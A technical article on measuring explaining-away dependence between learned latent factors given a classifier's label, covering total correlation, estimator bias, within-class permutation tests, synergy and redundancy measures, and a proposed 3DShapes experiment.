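The model learns the hidden types without using the label to define them, then predicts the label from the concepts, so the label is a common effect of the concepts. Suppose the label is "wearing jewellery", and either earrings or a necklace is enough for it to apply. Before we know the label, learning that someone has no earrings lowers the chance of a necklace from 50% to 37.5%, because the person is probably not dressed up. Once we know that the label applies, learning that they have no earrings raises the chance of a necklace to 100%.

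## How can the dependence be measured in a trained model?

To measure explaining-away dependence, we first choose which factor values to use. We can draw values from a generative model's prior and decode them into images, or encode real images and use the values that the encoder assigns.

Latent factors sampled from the prior are exactly independent, so by the two-class result, any two that each carry information about a two-class label must be dependent given that label. Measuring these samples shows only the size and sign of the dependence. To find out whether learned factors behave like the real factors behind a set of photographs, we have to encode the photographs.

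### Encoded factors

Encoded factors are only roughly independent, so we need to know how dependent they are before we fix the label. If TC(z) is their total correlation over all inputs, then

I(z;Y) − Σ I(zi;Y) = TC(z|Y) − TC(z)

The earlier formula left out TC(z) because it is zero for independent factors. For encoded factors, the left side measures only how much fixing the label changes their dependence. This change can be negative, as it was for the two causes that agreed 90% of the time.

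*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a simple way to estimate the total correlation, TC(z), by encoding 10,000 images, fitting a normal distribution to the encodings, and calculating TC from its covariances. A high value is strong evidence of dependence, but a low value doesn't prove independence because the method detects only correlation.

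We also have to choose between the average of the encoder's distribution for each image and a random value drawn from it. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves that the averages can be as dependent as we like while the random values stay close to independent. For example, suppose two factors' averages have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The random values then have a correlation of only 0.099. Their mutual information is less than 0.01 bits, compared with about 2.8 bits for the averages. Either choice is reasonable if we use it throughout.

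### Explaining away given the input

Factors can also explain each other away given a single input, which differs from explaining away given the label. A photograph of a grey wall could show white paint in dim light or dark paint in bright light. Given that photograph, learning that the light was bright makes dark paint more likely. But if a classifier labels photographs by the shape of the object in front of the wall, its label carries no information about paint or light, so the two stay independent given the label.

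In the 2000s, Geoffrey Hinton used the example of a house that jumps because of a truck or an earthquake to show why it is hard to infer the hidden causes in a large network. This is explaining away given the input, which here is the jump. Once we see the jump, each cause has a probability of about one half. A network that treats the causes as independent given the jump would assign a probability of one quarter to both having happened and one quarter to neither. The true probability of each of these outcomes is about 1 in 22,000.

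*Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in models that link many unknown functions, such as the steps by which proteins signal to each other. If two functions feed into a measured quantity, the measurement makes them dependent. A fully factorised approximation, which treats the functions as independent given the data, can't represent this dependence. The paper offers a version that keeps the dependence between functions with a common measured effect, but it takes more computation. In its simplest implementation, the time taken by the slowest step grows with the cube of the number of functions, rather than in proportion to it.

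The diagonal encoder in most variational autoencoders makes the same approximation. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) points out that this encoder can't capture dependence between factors for a given input. Simon and colleagues found that a more flexible encoder separated the factors less well, and *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) reports the same result for three kinds of autoencoder.

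A diagonal encoder can still produce factors that explain each other away given the label. The distribution of factors within a class is an average over all the inputs in that class:

q(z|Y=y) = average of q(z1|x) × q(z2|x) × … over inputs x with label y

Each term in the average is a product, but an average of products is not usually a product. Suppose an encoder reads two coins accurately from a picture. For any one picture, it has almost no uncertainty about either coin, so knowing one adds almost no information about the other. But across all the pictures in which the bell rang, the mutual information between the two coins is 0.25 bits.

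### Estimating the dependence from generated images

For factors drawn from the prior, we can estimate the dependence with the sampling method that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used to train their explainer. To find I(zi;Y) for one factor:

1. Draw a value of zi from the prior.
2. Keep it fixed while drawing the other factors many times. Decode each set of values, run the classifier on the images, and average its class probabilities. This estimates p(y|zi).
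3. Repeat for many values of zi, and average the results to estimate p(y).
4. Subtract the average uncertainty in p(y|zi) from the uncertainty in p(y).

To estimate I(z;Y), we sample all the factors together and use the classifier's probabilities for each resulting image, averaging over images for the same z only if the decoder adds noise. Subtracting each factor's own mutual information with Y from I(z;Y) gives TC(z|Y). To study the classifier's chosen label rather than a class drawn at random from its probabilities, we set the chosen class's probability to 1 and the rest to 0.

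The inner average needs many draws. With too few, the estimate of p(y|zi) varies by chance, which makes zi look more informative than it is. With a two-class label, this raises each factor's score by at most about 0.72/n bits, where n is the number of inner draws. Since we subtract these scores, the estimated dependence is too low. For the two coins and the bell, 25 inner draws would give about 0.16 bits on average instead of 0.19.

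O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 25 inner draws in training but 500 for their plots of the simulated classifiers. They made these 500 draws for each of 2,500 values of the factor under study, so each estimate required 1.25 million generated points.

### Counting encoded factors

For encoded images, we can't hold one factor fixed and redraw the others from their true distribution. The usual alternative is to divide each factor's range into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs with each label, but this makes the dependence look too large.

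*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) studies this error for recordings of pairs of neurons. With S stimuli, R bins per neuron and N samples, the error in the pair's joint information about the stimulus grows roughly as S × R²/N, while the error in each neuron's own information grows only as S × R/N. Chance patterns are more common in the joint responses because a pair has R² possible combinations of responses, compared with R responses for a single neuron.

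The same problem affects learned factors, with classes in place of stimuli. If two factors are independent within every class, counting will still show a dependence of roughly

S(R − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

With 10,000 images and 20 bins per factor, the bias is about 0.05 bits for two classes and more than 0.25 bits for ten. Lorenz and colleagues found that their corrections work well if N > 4 × S × R². Here N is the number of images, S the number of classes and R the number of bins per factor, so two classes would require more than 3,200 images and ten would require more than 16,000. One correction repeats the estimate on half and a quarter of the data, then extrapolates to an unlimited sample. Another shuffles the stimuli at random and subtracts the information that remains.

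### Shuffling within each class

To test whether the factors are dependent within a class, we should shuffle one factor's values among the inputs that share a label. This removes only the dependence between the factors and leaves each factor's distribution within the class unchanged. Shuffling the labels can't show whether this dependence exists, because it breaks every link between the factors and the label.

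In the auction, 21 of the 51 sold paintings aren't beautiful and 21 have no historical value, but none lacks both qualities. If we randomly shuffle the historical-value labels among the sold paintings, about nine will lack both on average. The difference between zero and nine measures the explaining-away dependence.

To test for dependence, we can repeat the shuffle 999 times. If no shuffled set shows as much dependence as the real data, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, explain that the false alarm rate of this kind of test stays within the chosen limit at any sample size if the variable we fix is discrete, as a label is. Neuroscientists also use the shuffle to reduce bias. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis* describes shuffling each response separately among trials with the same stimulus.

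### Why a label is easier to fix than a probability

When the label has only a few classes, testing for dependence given the label requires only an ordinary independence test within each class. Lu and colleagues' pairwise test benefits from this when Y is a class. Conditioning on the exact probability that a classifier computes is much harder, because two images rarely have the same probability, so there are usually no groups of images within which to shuffle values.

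Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this difficulty is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose a test of dependence given a continuous variable has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the factors are conditionally independent. Then it can't detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time, however much data it has. They note that the proof doesn't apply if the variable we condition on takes only two values, because we can then test each value separately and combine the results.

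One solution is to group similar probabilities into bins and shuffle within each bin. Chen and colleagues prove that this is approximately valid if the factors' distributions hardly change within a bin. Wide bins can create dependence. For example, a link and an urgent demand are independent given the exact probability from the third spam filter. But a bin for all probabilities below 0.4 would contain every combination except "both", so within that bin a link would seem to rule out an urgent demand.

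Shah and Peters propose predicting each factor from the fixed variable, then testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is reliable if the predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss dependence that doesn't show up as correlation.

### Synergy and redundancy

Researchers who study neural networks often measure synergy (what two sources reveal about a target only together) and redundancy (what either reveals alone). If the sources are independent, synergy minus redundancy equals the explaining-away dependence. Partial information decomposition separates synergy and redundancy from the information unique to each source. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that there are only three standard equations for these four parts. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of one part, and some of the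 properties they want from that definition are incompatible.

A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts of information. In the version of the bell where the second coin lands heads only a quarter of the time, the coins separately reveal 0.549 and 0.204 bits, so the parts are:

| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.204 |
| Unique to the first coin | 0.345 |
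| Unique to the second coin | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.405 |

Synergy minus redundancy is 0.201 bits, whichever definition we choose. Synergy alone is larger than the dependence whenever there is any redundancy, so it can't be used as a substitute.

With more sources, the number of parts grows too fast to calculate. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid this with two averages that don't depend on the definition:

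average redundancy = Σ I(zi;Y) / I(z;Y)

average vulnerability = Σ I(zi;Y | all other sources) / I(z;Y)

Average redundancy is the number of sources that can each provide a typical piece of information about the target alone. Average vulnerability is the number of sources whose loss would make that piece unavailable. For two fair coins and the bell, average redundancy is about 0.77 and average vulnerability is about 1.23.

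For independent factors, the separate amounts of information can't add up to more than the joint amount, so average redundancy can't exceed 1. If the average redundancy of encoded factors is above 1, they are not independent.

The averages can hide opposite patterns. In an example from Gutknecht and colleagues, the target consists of the XOR of two fair bits and a third bit that two other sources both copy. Both averages are 1, as they would be if a single source held all the information. Fixing the target adds one bit of dependence between the XOR bits and removes one bit between the copies, so the total doesn't change. Measuring each pair separately would show both effects.

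### Measurements in neural networks

Gutknecht and colleagues measured these averages in ten networks trained from different random starts to classify MNIST digits. Each network had five hidden layers, three of them with only five neurons. The researchers limited each neuron's activity to eight levels, rounding each value at random to the level just above or just below it. Without a step like this, a network with continuous activity can in theory preserve all the information in its input, and changes in the measured information mostly reflect how the researchers chose the bins.

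At the end of training, all ten networks had higher average redundancy about the digit in the two deeper five-neuron layers than in the first. Average vulnerability fell in every layer. Gutknecht and colleagues conclude that the digit became available from a growing number of individual neurons. As with neural collapse, this is closer to the opposite of explaining away, because fixing the label removes much of the dependence between neurons that carry the same information about it. The measurements used the true digit as the target, but the networks classified 99.89% of the training images correctly, so using their own labels would make little difference.

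Vulnerability also predicted how much accuracy the network lost when the researchers switched off a neuron, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across all three layers. Switching off one neuron reduced accuracy by 2.8 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers had silenced a random neuron in that layer throughout training, the loss was below 0.3 points, because this training kept the network from depending on any single neuron.

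The choice of estimator can matter as much as the network. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares estimates of the information about the label in small MNIST networks. An estimator based on distances between neighbouring points gives about 2.7 to 2.8 bits in all three layers. Another, based on which neurons are active, gives about 0.95 bits in the first layer, rising to 2.0 in the last. In the first layer, the two estimates differ by more than one bit, which is the most explaining-away dependence that a two-class label can produce. Using one estimator for the joint information and the other for the separate amounts would therefore be unsafe.

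In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied two independent sources, an image and the random cropping and flipping applied to it during training. Their theory uses the information that the two sources jointly carry about the network's output, minus the information each carries separately. Because the sources are independent, this difference equals the explaining-away dependence between them. They argue that networks with more of this dependence should generalise better.

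They tested this on image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A second network tried to predict each classifier's output from the original image, without knowing how the first had cropped or flipped it. Its errors gave an upper limit on this ratio:

I(output; noise | image) / I(output; image and noise)

Networks with a higher ratio had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79. But the numerator also includes any information the noise alone carries about the output, so the result doesn't isolate explaining away. The networks also differed in depth, which could affect both the ratio and the gap.

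Work on language models usually measures synergy about something other than a label. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, by synergy. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter reduced scores on math problems more than adding it to random heads. According to Riedl and Rosas, the ranking is based on how well pairs of heads predict their own later activity. It therefore can't show whether two heads become dependent once we know the model's answer.

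### An experiment with known factors

A more direct test would use images whose true factors are known and independent. The 3DShapes images are suitable because they include every combination of six factors equally often, including ten object colours and ten wall colours. We could divide each set of colours into two groups of five and build several labels from the groups:

| Label | True dependence between the colours, given the label |
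|---|---|
| 1 if either colour is in its first group | 0.19 bits |
| 1 if exactly one colour is in its first group | 1 bit |
| Four classes, one for each combination of groups | 0 |
| 1 if the object's colour is in its first group | 0 |

We would train an accurate classifier for each label and many autoencoders on the images alone. For each autoencoder, we would find the learned factors that best match the two colours, then measure the dependence between them, both overall and given each classifier's label. With all 480,000 images, 20 bins per factor and two classes, the counting error would be about 0.001 bits.

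Using several labels matters because a mixture of the two colours could match the true dependence for one label by chance, but would be much less likely to match it for all four. If the autoencoders with the best-separated factors also came closest to the true values, that would be useful evidence of recovery. We could also rotate the two factors in a successful model, which should change the dependence without losing any information about the images.

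Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculated the dependence given the label for simulated points in a plane. Lu and colleagues recovered two simulated causes that were dependent given Y. *A Sober Look* covers 3DShapes and seven other image datasets, with 50 random starts for each setting of each method, and measures the learned factors' overall dependence. Running classifiers on the same images and sorting the learned factors by label would make it possible to measure their dependence given the label.
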